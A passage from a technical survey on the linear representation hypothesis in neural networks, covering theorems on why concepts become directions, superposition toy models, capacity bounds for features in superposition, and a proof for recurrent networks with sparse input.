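Park and colleagues' theorem, which connects shared word differences to probes and steering vectors, goes only part of the way. Recall that a language model scores each word y by the dot product of a context vector λ with a word vector γ(y). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* writes the change of axes behind the causal inner product as

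g(y) = A (γ(y) − γ_0) and ℓ = A^(−T) λ

where A is any invertible matrix, A^(−T) is the transpose of its inverse, and γ_0 is a constant vector. In the new dot product ℓ · g(y) the two matrices cancel, leaving λ · γ(y) − λ · γ_0. The last term is the same for every word, so it drops out when the model turns scores into probabilities. The predictions therefore leave A undetermined, and Park and colleagues are free to choose the one that puts independently variable concepts at right angles.

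The theorem assumes that each concept has a shared direction and works out what follows, so it does not predict that such directions exist. Some of the supporting evidence has also weakened. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* disputes what the reported right angles prove. Lee and colleagues note that random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and that a change of axes called whitening can produce near-right angles even when the concepts cannot vary independently. The finding that many word pairs share a difference vector does not depend on those right angles and still needs an explanation.

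### How next-word training could align the pairs

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two explanations, both for a simplified world in which every concept is either present or absent. Each word corresponds to one complete list of concept values, and the lists for "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. A context fixes some values and leaves others open, so "The ruler of the kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The model gives each context d a vector f(d) and each word a vector g, then applies the softmax function to their dot products to compute probabilities, as before.

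Contexts that leave gender open supply the first explanation. Suppose that in all of them the model gives the same log-odds k for female over male, whichever pair of words is in question:

f(d) · (g("queen") − g("king")) = k
f(d) · (g("woman") − g("man")) = k

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the two difference vectors has a dot product of zero with f(d). If this holds for every such context, the two difference vectors are identical within the subspace those contexts span and can differ only outside it. The assumption holds if, for example, all concepts are statistically independent. Real text often violates it, since the odds of a female word are different after a sentence about a monarch than after one about a nurse. Jiang and colleagues themselves call it stringent.

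Their other explanation drops it and looks at contexts that settle the gender. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero. Write Δ for g("queen") − g("king"), w_F for the vector of a context that fixes the gender as female, and w_M for one that fixes it as male. The relevant part of the training loss is

exp(−Δ · w_F) + exp(Δ · w_M)

The loss can always get smaller but never reaches zero, so gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss, keeps lengthening Δ. An earlier theorem about classifiers shows that the direction of Δ approaches the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on w_F and w_M, so "woman" minus "man" ends up with the same direction.

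Suppose w_F = (1, 1) and w_M = (−1, 1), and that "queen" minus "king" starts at (0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" at (0, −2). With very small training steps, both vectors grow along the first axis and shrink along the second. By the time each has reached 3 on the first axis, their second coordinates are about 0.06 and −0.18, and the angle between them has fallen from 180 degrees to less than 5.

The theorem covers only this small part of training, with the context vectors fixed and each context determining one concept and nothing else. A companion theorem lets the context vectors change too, provided that all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions. The differences between contexts then align with the differences between words, so a probe and a steering vector for gender coincide without Park and colleagues'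 change of axes.

Neither argument depends on features being rare. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, each concept's chance of being present, given the concepts it depended on, was between 30% and 70%. With three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97. The linear structure remained reasonably good when the researchers used fewer dimensions, left out some contexts or switched to Adam, a more common training method.

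LLaMA-2 matched the prediction less closely. Jiang and colleagues took passages in French and Spanish, averaged the difference between the model's representations of the two versions, and compared it with 27 directions derived from word pairs. The matching language direction stood out, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. The researchers suggest that natural language is more complicated than their model and that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

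The setting also contains no network. Each context has its own vector, which training can move freely. Jiang and colleagues see this as a strength, because linear structure then does not depend on a particular architecture. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem with a similar implication: under certain conditions, models that give the same probabilities either all have a given linear property or all lack it. But because Jiang and colleagues' setting has no network, it also omits hidden layers.

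### Directions from accurate predictions

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reach linear structure without gradient descent. They assume that training has succeeded, so that the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and ask what its last-layer vector f(x) for a text x must then contain. For any word y and a reference word y_0,

log p(y | x) − log p(y_0 | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y_0))

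If f(x) has a thousand dimensions, a thousand such equations determine it, as long as none of the word differences is a combination of the others. So f(x) is a fixed linear function of the log-probabilities of words. The harder part of the proof replaces words with concepts and arrives at

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c_i | x)]_i + b

Here each c_i is one possible combination of concept values, p(c_i | x) is its probability given the text x, and A and b are the same for all texts.

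The concepts may have more than two values, may depend on one another in any way, and again need not be rare. But the proof assumes that the text and the next word are related only through the concepts, and that together they almost determine the concepts' values. It also requires a large set of words that each shift the concept probabilities only slightly, which is more plausible for "the" than for "queen". Replacing one of these words with another after the same text must also not change the concept probabilities by large factors.

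If two texts differ in one concept with two values, the difference between their vectors lies along a single direction, and its length is proportional to the change in that concept's log-odds. Measured from even odds, the vector for "this text is in French" doubles in length when the probability of French rises from 90% to about 99%. The scaling property therefore holds if the strength of the feature means the log-odds of French, but not if it means the amount of French in the text.

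To test the result, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of the 27 word-pair concepts in models from the LLaMA, Pythia and DeepSeek families. Each classifier's weights closely matched the difference vector of its own concept and not those of the other 26. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test, since the classifiers were trained on the same pairs used to compute the difference vectors, and vectors for unrelated concepts would be nearly at right angles anyway. Sparse autoencoders did less well on the same concepts. In three Pythia models, the average correlation between a classifier's estimate and the best-matching autoencoder feature stayed below 0.8 for all four autoencoder designs tested.

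### The last layer and the middle layers

Jiang's and Liu's theorems apply only to the last layer, as does Park and colleagues' argument, because all three start from the step that turns a vector into word probabilities. Most of the evidence for linear representations comes from earlier layers. Lee and colleagues collected results showing that probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle of a model and get worse towards the end. Probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the model. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the best layer was the 15th of 28. The known nonlinear representations come mostly from the last layer, where the theorems predict linear ones. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

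In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a vector that a middle layer writes remains in the last layer's activations unless a later layer cancels it. But the theorems constrain only the final total. Two middle layers could both write in a tangled form that a later layer untangles, and this would not contradict the theorems.

Saurez and colleagues try to close the gap with an argument about architecture. Attention heads in every layer pass information on through fixed matrices. They select tokens nonlinearly, but what they copy is a linear function of the activations. Suppose the dot product w · h, with fixed weights w, recovers a feature's value from the activations h in every context. Changing h at right angles to w doesn't change the dot product, so the recovered value depends only on the component of h along one fixed direction.

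The reasoning is sound and applies to middle layers, but it assumes from the start that features can be read linearly. It shows that features which attention reads linearly have a consistent direction, but not how many features are like that. In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on unseen problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the representations of the numbers formed a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a linear readout encourages linear storage, but a nonlinear one allows other kinds. The next layer of a transformer contains nonlinear neurons as well as attention heads, and those neurons could together decode a feature that a linear probe can't.

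*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer whose activations hold the symbols of a grammar in separate linear subspaces. This proves that a transformer can store a fairly complicated kind of feature this way. Here too, it remains an open question whether training produces this kind of storage.

### Exact solutions for every layer

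Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, avoid the restriction to the last layer by studying a simpler network. Their inputs have two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), and the network itself is linear. Leaving out an overall average, the mean activation vector for each kind of object is

s S + c C + s c I

where s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. S and C are the directions for shape and colour. The vector I is an interaction, which is exactly what the addition property rules out. Among red objects the step from circle to square is 2(S + I), and among blue objects it is 2(S − I). If S and I are at right angles, the cosine between these steps is

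α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |I|² / |S|²

Yang and colleagues call α "abstraction". It equals 1 when the shape direction is the same for both colours, which is when a probe trained on red objects transfers best to blue ones.

The inputs have their own value of ν, and so do the target outputs that the network learns to produce. With one hidden layer, training ends at the geometric mean of the two:

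ν_end = √(ν_input × ν_target)

If the targets encode shape and colour separately, ν_target is zero and the final directions are perfectly parallel, however tangled the inputs are. Adding layers gives the targets more influence on the final directions. Suppose ν_input is 1, so that the two shape steps start at right angles, and ν_target is 0.04. A network with one hidden layer ends with a cosine of 0.67 between the two steps. A network with four ends with cosines of 0.31, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.86, from the first hidden layer to the last.

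This theorem about training covers middle layers and assumes neither rare features nor linear readability, but its other assumptions are severe. Besides linearity, it requires squared error instead of the loss that language models use, output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden layer, and data that treats the two values of each concept symmetrically. For deeper networks, the layers must also grow at the same rate.

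The theory also doesn't explain why middle layers work best in language models. Its solution moves steadily from the geometry of the inputs to that of the last layer, so alignment can rise or fall with depth but cannot peak in the middle. Alignment is a different measure from probe accuracy or steering strength, but an explanation would presumably need something that reduces linear structure in the last layers, and this theory has no such mechanism.

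Yang and colleagues' results on the course of training may carry over better. When inputs and targets are reasonably clean, alignment can rise above its final value and then decline. Smaller initial weights bring alignment closer to perfect and keep it there longer. A model might therefore have nearly parallel directions only because training stopped before they drifted apart. Several of the predictions held in small image networks, where alignment was better in deeper layers, in deeper networks, and with smaller initial weights.

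Their theorem for nonlinear networks covers only a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. It shows that ReLU never improves a positive alignment and generally weakens it, so concept directions should be better aligned before the nonlinearity than after it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, using 18 pairs of languages with 80 word pairs each. They measured alignment in the model's final activations, then replaced the nonlinear function in the block just before them with one that passes its input through unchanged. Alignment improved for all 18 language pairs. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

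## How sparsity lets one layer hold many directions

The theorems about training give reasons for features to become directions, but they don't cover how many directions one layer can hold, which depends mainly on sparsity. In the example with French, question and city, two neurons could hold three features because the features rarely occurred together, but the directions were chosen by hand. Elhage and colleagues investigated whether training finds such arrangements on its own.

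### A small network that rebuilds its input

Their toy model compresses a list of feature values and then tries to recover it:

h = W x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The list x contains m feature values, and h contains d numbers, one per neuron, with d smaller than m. Column i of W is the direction W_i of feature i. The model reads the features back from h along the same directions, using the transpose Wᵀ, so output i is ReLU(W_i · h + b_i), where the constant b_i is the bias. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, and errors on more important features count for more.

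Without the ReLU, such a model does best by storing the d most important features at right angles and dropping the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two neurons and five features of unequal importance. On dense data, the model stored only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

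Splitting the loss by the number of active features shows why. If each feature is active with probability q, and L_k is the average loss on inputs with exactly k active features, the expected loss is

L = (1 − q)^m L_0 + m q (1 − q)^(m−1) L_1 + ½ m (m − 1) q² (1 − q)^(m−2) L_2 + …

L_0 is the loss on an empty input, which is zero as long as no bias is positive. The next term shrinks in proportion to q and the one after it in proportion to q², so when q is small enough, nearly all the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. With five features and q = 0.01, inputs with one active feature are about 50 times as common as inputs with two.

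For one active feature i with value 1, and equal importance for all features, the loss is

(1 − ReLU(W_i · W_i + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

The first part measures how badly the model rebuilds the active feature, and the sum measures interference with the absent ones. If the biases are zero, an overlap W_j · W_i adds to the loss only when it is positive, so directions more than 90 degrees apart add no interference. In a linear model, a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size. Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting problem to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on a sphere would spread out.

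The single-feature term dominates only when mq, the average number of active features, is well below 1, so q must be smaller when there are more features. With a million features and q = 0.00001, each feature is very rare, but an average input still has ten active ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that in trained toy models each feature often overlaps with only a few others, which loosens this condition because interference from several features is less likely to add up.

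### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose the five features are equally important and have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, with every bias zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings before the ReLU are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

because cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809. ReLU removes the two negative readings. The active feature comes out correctly and each of its neighbours comes out as 0.309 instead of 0, so the squared error is 2 × 0.309², or about 0.19. A model that keeps two features at right angles and drops three makes no error on a kept feature and an error of 1 on a dropped one, which averages 0.6.

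The whole saving comes from the ReLU. Without it, the negative readings would also add to the error, bringing it to 1.5. The best linear readout of the pentagon shrinks every reading to 40% of its size, but its error is still 0.6, the same as dropping three features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the general rule for features that are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance. No choice of directions and linear readout gets the total squared error below (m − d) times the variance of one feature.

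They also work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in one neuron as +1 and −1. Two ReLUs, one for positive values and one for negative, read both features correctly unless both are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, this readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear probe accounts for half, however sparse the features are. A feature can therefore score poorly on a linear probe even though it has a direction and the next layer can read it almost perfectly.

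With two active features in the pentagon, the result depends on which two. If they are neighbours, each reads 1.309 and the other three readings are negative, so the total error is still 0.19. If they are not neighbours, their vectors partly cancel:

W_1 + W_3 = 0.618 W_2

The layer is now in exactly the state that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.618, so no readout of any kind can distinguish the two cases. The readout used here gives 0.19 for each of the two active features and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and the error is 1.69.

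The next table compares the expected total squared error of three arrangements when each feature is either absent or present with value 1. Stored features have zero bias, and the model always outputs the average value of a dropped feature.

| Chance that each feature is active | Two stored, three dropped | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
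| 10% | 0.270 | 0.130 | 0.142 |
| 1% | 0.0297 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

The best arrangement changes in the same order as in the trained models. The pentagon's lead at 1% is tiny, but a negative bias can increase it. With a bias of −0.447 and directions of squared length 1.447, the model still outputs 1 for an active feature and exactly 0 for its neighbours, but it also outputs 0 for any feature weaker than about 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that trained pentagons do this to a lesser degree, with slightly negative biases and slightly longer vectors.

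The arrangement of features changes abruptly. In models with two features and one neuron, the best solution jumps between dropping a feature and storing the two as opposites. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, features formed opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, and triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons at other levels. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their model. That seems right, because Scherlis and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, changed the objective to a quadratic one and found large blocks of overlapping features instead of the small shapes that the ReLU model forms.

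A finding about correlated features may carry over better to large models. Features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles where there was room, and features that never occurred together got opposite directions. One model had ten neurons and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always occurred together. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. If large models do the same, interference on real inputs could be lower than we would calculate by assuming that features are independent.

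Overlapping directions also make weights harder to study. In the pentagon, WᵀW connects each feature to its neighbours with a weight of 0.309, although the task needs no such connection. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to see such interference as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than one example at a time.

### Sparse features without directions

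The toy model cannot be evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because the hypothesis is built into its equation, h = W x, which gives each feature a direction, scales that direction by the feature's value, and adds the results. In this model, sparsity determines how many directions fit and how they are arranged, but not whether features are directions.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(W x), where the activation vectors of different features don't always add. Suppose two features have the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Alone, they produce the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together, their weighted sums cancel and the layer outputs (0, 0) instead of (1, 1). Each feature alone still has a direction, and its activation vector scales with the feature's value, so the layer represents both features correctly if at most one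 is active at a time. The proof for recurrent networks depends on the same fact.

However, a network can have rare features without representing them as directions. Brian Chen and Chris Olah described two counterexamples in a January 2024 update from Anthropic. They had trained one-layer language models with a penalty that kept most neurons inactive, in an attempt to give each neuron a single meaning. One neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including "it" before "'s" and "many" before "of", and the three could not be separated using the neurons' activations alone. The model could still distinguish them by using information in the residual stream, the running total that carries activations past the neurons.

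They then trained a model without that bypass, and it performed much worse. One of its neurons fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". After a weak response, the model predicted words such as "was" and "said", and after a strong one it predicted "acy".

Here the length of the vector, and not its direction, determines which feature is present. Chen and Olah show how the model's last step can read such a code. Let one neuron's output x be 1, 2 or 3 for features A, B and C, and let the scores for the three matching predictions be

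x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8.

At x = 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A scores highest. At x = 2 they are 2, 3 and 2, so B does, and at x = 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so C does. This code fails the scaling test, since doubling the vector for A produces the vector for B. It works only because the features are on or off and never coincide, which is an extreme form of sparsity. A proof that sparse features have directions therefore needs more than sparsity, such as a restriction on the network or on the values that features take.

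Chen and Olah had to distort their model heavily to produce this code, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary language models. Later in 2024, Csordás and colleagues reported magnitude-based codes in trained recurrent networks.

### How many features fit

The toy model gives no formula for large layers with several active features. Garg and colleagues proved one in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. They look for the smallest number of neurons d that lets a layer meet both of their conditions, linear representation (f = A z) and linear accessibility within ε. The layer must meet them for every list z with at most k non-zero values, all between −1 and 1. The designer may choose any A and any matrix B whose columns are the probes, but the same two matrices must work for every combination of active features.

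The table below gives their bounds and an older result on nonlinear decoding. The last column is for a million features with ten active at a time. It uses natural logarithms and drops all constants, including the dependence on ε, so the numbers are useful only for comparing rates of growth, not for estimating how many neurons a layer needs.

| Decoding | Order of d | m = 1,000,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
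| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,382 |
| Linear, necessary | (k² / log k) log(m/k) | 500 |
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 |

In all three rows, d grows only with the logarithm of m, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Going from a million features to a trillion doubles the first number, while doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it.

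Garg and colleagues choose directions at random to prove that k² log m neurons are enough. Each entry of A is +1/√d or −1/√d, decided by a coin flip, and the same directions serve as probes. The dot product, or overlap, of two columns is then an average of d random signs, typically about 1/√d in size. If every overlap is below ε/k, k active features together cause an error below ε. Making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many neurons, and the factor log m is needed to keep all the overlaps below the bound at once.

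The constants in this proof make the result weaker than the table might suggest. The construction needs about 22,000 neurons, or one for every 45 features, to represent a million features with ten active and ε = 0.5. That ε is just small enough to tell whether an on-or-off feature is present. For ε = 0.1, it needs about 550,000 neurons, so there is little superposition. Another construction might need fewer.

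The lower bound is harder to prove because A and B can be chosen separately. The stored directions can then be almost parallel to one another, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' stored directions. This is impossible if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and ε is small. The proof therefore uses the matrix BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is the interference from feature j when reading feature i.

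The matrix's diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features includes a pair with interference above ε/k. In a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each such pair, every group of that size contains a line. Turán's theorem implies that such a graph has enough lines for at least 2k features to interfere with the reading of some other feature. At least k of them push the reading the same way, so switching on those k produces an error above ε.

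For k = 10 and a million features, this argument applies when ε is above about 0.07. It also covers simple nonlinear readouts. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't lower the bound for on-or-off features, because neither can reverse the order of a probe's readings on two inputs. This is consistent with the pentagon, where the ReLU reduced the squared error by removing negative readings but could not correct the reading of 0.62 for an absent feature when the two present features each read 0.19.

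The nonlinear method in the last row of the table finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activation vector. This recovers every k-sparse list exactly if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. But it requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer cannot do in one step. The difference between k² and k therefore comes from requiring that features be immediately available to the next layer.

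### Most combinations instead of all

Reading every combination correctly is a strict requirement. A million features have about 3 × 10⁵³ combinations of ten, and hardly any of them will ever occur in a text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead for a high chance of success on one set of active features, fixed without regard to the directions. The directions are random, the probes are the same vectors, and the feature values may follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the directions. Without noise, all m readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

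d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2m / δ)

So on the order of k log m neurons is enough for a typical set of active features. In Garg and colleagues' worst case, all k interfering features push a reading in the same direction, so the error grows in proportion to k. In a typical set, some push it up and others push it down, so the error grows only as the square root of k. With a million features, ten active, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,500 neurons, compared with 22,000 for the guarantee that covers every combination.

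The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. A layer of 1,500 neurons may misread some sets of ten features every time they occur, and the probability bound cannot rule out that one of those sets is common in real text. The directions in a trained network are also not random. Training might place features that often occur together farther apart, as in Elhage and colleagues' models, which would make the bound pessimistic, or it might leave related features close together. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. The numerical tests, with 40,000 trials per setting, also used random directions, so they support the calculation but not its application to trained networks.

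Vompa also tested whether nonlinear decoding finds more in real activations. The usual sparse autoencoder computes its feature values in a single step, so it has roughly the limits of a linear reader. Adding 16 rounds of correction increased the share of variance it explained in the image model CLIP from 70% to 76%. In the language model Qwen3-4B, the same change didn't increase the variance explained, and predictions made from the rebuilt activations got slightly worse. Another nonlinear method, which picks out one feature at a time, more than halved the damage to Qwen's predictions. This suggests that single-step autoencoders miss some usable structure, but doesn't show that the models themselves decode their features this way.

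### Computing with features in superposition

Storing features in a layer is useful only if later layers can use them. Garg and colleagues point out that if the next layer has a thousand neurons, it computes only a thousand weighted sums, so it cannot extract exponentially many features one by one.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can compute with neurons shared between features. They trained a layer of 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. On dense data, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, more of the neurons served several, and when each feature was active once in a thousand inputs, every neuron served several.

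*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a network for the harder task of determining, for every pair of on-or-off features, whether both are present. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), but with one neuron per pair, a thousand features would require 499,500 neurons. Instead, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are present. The output for a pair is the average of all the neurons whose subsets include both features. Other active features can also set off some of these neurons, but if few features are active, the average stays close to the right answer.

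When the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows like √m, apart from logarithmic factors, while the number of pairs grows like m². If each input feature has its own neuron, the number of neurons needs to grow only like a power of log m. These logarithmic factors can still be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that the published bound of log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorem is about very large networks and gives no practical estimate.

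The construction also depends on reading the features accurately. Hänni and colleagues prove that if probes can barely separate the presence of two features from their absence, it may be impossible for any single layer to make "both present" linearly readable. Errors can build up over many layers, so their deeper networks alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce the errors. They assume sparse on-or-off features throughout and leave open whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

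Computing features in superposition takes many more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit consider networks that must be able to output any chosen list of N pairs in any order. Specifying one of the N! possible orders takes about N log₂ N bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of d neurons has on the order of d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, d must be at least of order √(N log N). For a million outputs, log₂ N is about 20, so the limit is roughly 4,500 neurons with constants dropped. Storing a million features with a fixed number active takes only a multiple of log N neurons. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit when at most two inputs are active. They say no earlier result had ruled out computing exponentially many features in superposition. The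 limit doesn't contradict Hänni and colleagues, because it applies to a design that can handle every such list, and one particular function may need fewer neurons.

It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a 50-neuron network that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply ReLU to 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it appeared to be computing in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the set-up had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the task. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

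Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With squared error, it computed half the features and dropped the others, even though the features were sparse. When they instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network computed all 100 features, although its outputs were on average about a fifth too small. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 features. This arrangement is similar to the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

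## The proof for recurrent networks with sparse input

When only one feature is active, a layer of the form h = ReLU(W x) represents it along a straight line. A recurrent network is harder to analyse because it applies ReLU again at every step. An input from fifty steps ago has passed through ReLU fifty times, and each time it was mixed with whatever else was in the hidden state.

The line bends because new inputs mix with earlier ones in the hidden state. Suppose earlier inputs have left (0, −1) there, and a new input of size x adds x (1, 1). The hidden state is then (x, x − 1), which traces a straight line as x grows. ReLU changes this to (x, 0) when x is below 1 and leaves it unchanged when x is above 1, so the line now has a corner. The next step can add another. Sharma writes that a nonlinearity in the recurrence "immediately breaks the linear representation hypothesis", because each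 feature then lies along a curve.

Sharma's June 2025 thesis gives a condition under which no corners form, and Sharma and colleagues repeat the proof with some additions in the appendices of their 2026 conference paper. Sharma first proves, without ReLU, that a linear recurrent network must forget old inputs to perform tolerably on long sequences. Rare inputs are therefore hardly ever in the hidden state at the same time, and Sharma uses this result when adding ReLU back.

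### One direction for each age

Without ReLU, and with a single number x_t as the input at each step, the network is

h_t = w_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1}

where the vector w_x is the only column of W_x. Starting from h_0 = 0, the first three hidden states are

h_1 = w_x x_1
h_2 = w_x x_2 + W_h w_x x_1
h_3 = w_x x_3 + W_h w_x x_2 + W_h² w_x x_1

Each step multiplies everything already in the hidden state by W_h once more. If s is the age of an input, meaning the number of steps since it arrived, then

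h_t = Σ_s w_s x_{t−s}, with w_s = W_h^s w_x

and s running from 0 to t − 1. This has the same form as Elhage and colleagues' sum of feature values times directions. The input at age s is the feature, and w_s is its direction. Scaling and addition both hold exactly, however dense the inputs are.

For example, let w_x be (1, 1), and let W_h be 0.8 times the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix rotates a vector anticlockwise by a quarter turn and shortens it by a fifth. An input of 1 followed by zeros gives the hidden states (1, 1), (−0.8, 0.8), (−0.64, −0.64), (0.512, −0.512) and so on, spiralling towards zero. After four steps the vector points in its original direction at about 41% of its original length, so an input of 1 from four steps ago gives the same hidden state as a new input of about 0.41.

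After a thousand steps, the sum has a thousand terms. This is not a problem in a linear network, where the terms add. With ReLU they interact, and the proof will need all but one of them to be zero or negligible.

### Why a linear network has to forget

The k-delay task, a standard memory test that Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2002, provides the reason to neglect old inputs. At each step, the network has to output the input from k steps earlier, or zero if there was none. With k = 2, the correct outputs for the inputs 5, 0, 3, 0, 0 are 0, 0, 5, 0, 3. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, w_y · h_t.

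At any step, the network needs the input it must output now and the k inputs it must output later. If each input is a list of d features, Shi and colleagues count d(k + 1) combinations of feature and age that the hidden state must keep available. When each input has only one feature, a linear network with k + 1 neurons can do the task perfectly. The new input goes into the first neuron, W_h moves every value along by one neuron per step, and the output reads the last neuron before its value is discarded.

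Jaeger proved that the memory capacity of a linear network, measured by what weighted sums can recover, is at most its number of neurons. Sparse inputs can take fewer neurons to remember. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (2016) found that the size of a randomly connected network had to grow in proportion to the number of non-zero inputs, but only logarithmically with the total size of the input.

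To find the loss on the k-delay task, let

a_s = w_y · w_s

This is the amount that an input of 1 adds to the output s steps later. A perfect network has a_k = 1 and every other a_s equal to zero. Sharma assumes that the inputs are independent and that each is non-zero with probability p. Let V and μ be the variance and mean of one input, counting the zeros. The expected squared error is the variance of the error plus the square of its mean, so at any step t after the first k it is

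L_t = V [ (a_k − 1)² + Σ_{s≠k} a_s² ] + μ² ( Σ_s a_s − 1 )²

None of these terms can be negative, so nothing cancels the sum of the a_s², which gains a term at every step. Unless a_s goes to zero with age, this sum grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, and so does the average loss over it.

Since a_s = w_y · W_h^s w_x, its behavior as s grows depends on the powers of W_h, and these depend on the spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W_h. If ρ is below 1, the powers shrink to zero, and so does a_s. If ρ is 1 or more, a_s can still go to zero, but only by an exact coincidence. The vectors that repeated multiplication by W_h shrinks to zero then form a subspace smaller than the whole space. The loss stays finite only if w_x lies exactly in that subspace, or if w_y is exactly orthogonal to the part of W_h^s w_x that does not shrink to zero.

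Suppose W_h multiplies the first entry of a vector by 1.2 and the second by 0.5. If w_x is exactly (0, 1), no input reaches the first entry. If w_x is (0.001, 1), an input of 1 contributes 0.001 × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9, to the first entry after fifty steps. Exceptional weights like (0, 1) have measure zero, which means that a random draw from any ordinary continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting them. Sharma considers it practically impossible for an optimiser to stay exactly at such weights in floating-point arithmetic.

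The published proof has a small flaw here, because it takes the limit of W_h^s as s grows, and that limit need not exist. For example, a pure 90-degree rotation has a spectral radius of 1, and its powers cycle through four matrices. The subspace argument reaches the same conclusion without a limit, so the result still holds.

Sharma also proves the converse in the thesis. If ρ is below 1, the a_s shrink at least as fast as the terms of a convergent geometric series, and L_t converges to a finite value. For linear recurrence, a finite long-run loss is therefore equivalent to a spectral radius below 1, apart from the exceptional weights. Under these conditions, the network's starting state has no lasting effect, which researchers call the echo state property. A network that only ever sees short sequences could still have a spectral radius above 1, and it might do well for twenty steps and fail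 later.

### How rare the inputs must be

Once ρ is below 1, an input that is s steps old contributes roughly ρ^s times as much to the hidden state as it did when it was new. Let ε be the smallest contribution worth counting, relative to a new input. The memory window T is then the number of steps it takes to fall to that level:

T = log ε / log ρ, rounded up to a whole number

The estimate ρ^s is reliable only for large s, because some matrices stretch a vector for a few steps before shrinking it. The windows for these matrices are longer than the formula suggests. The estimate is exact for a rotation combined with shortening, as in the example above.

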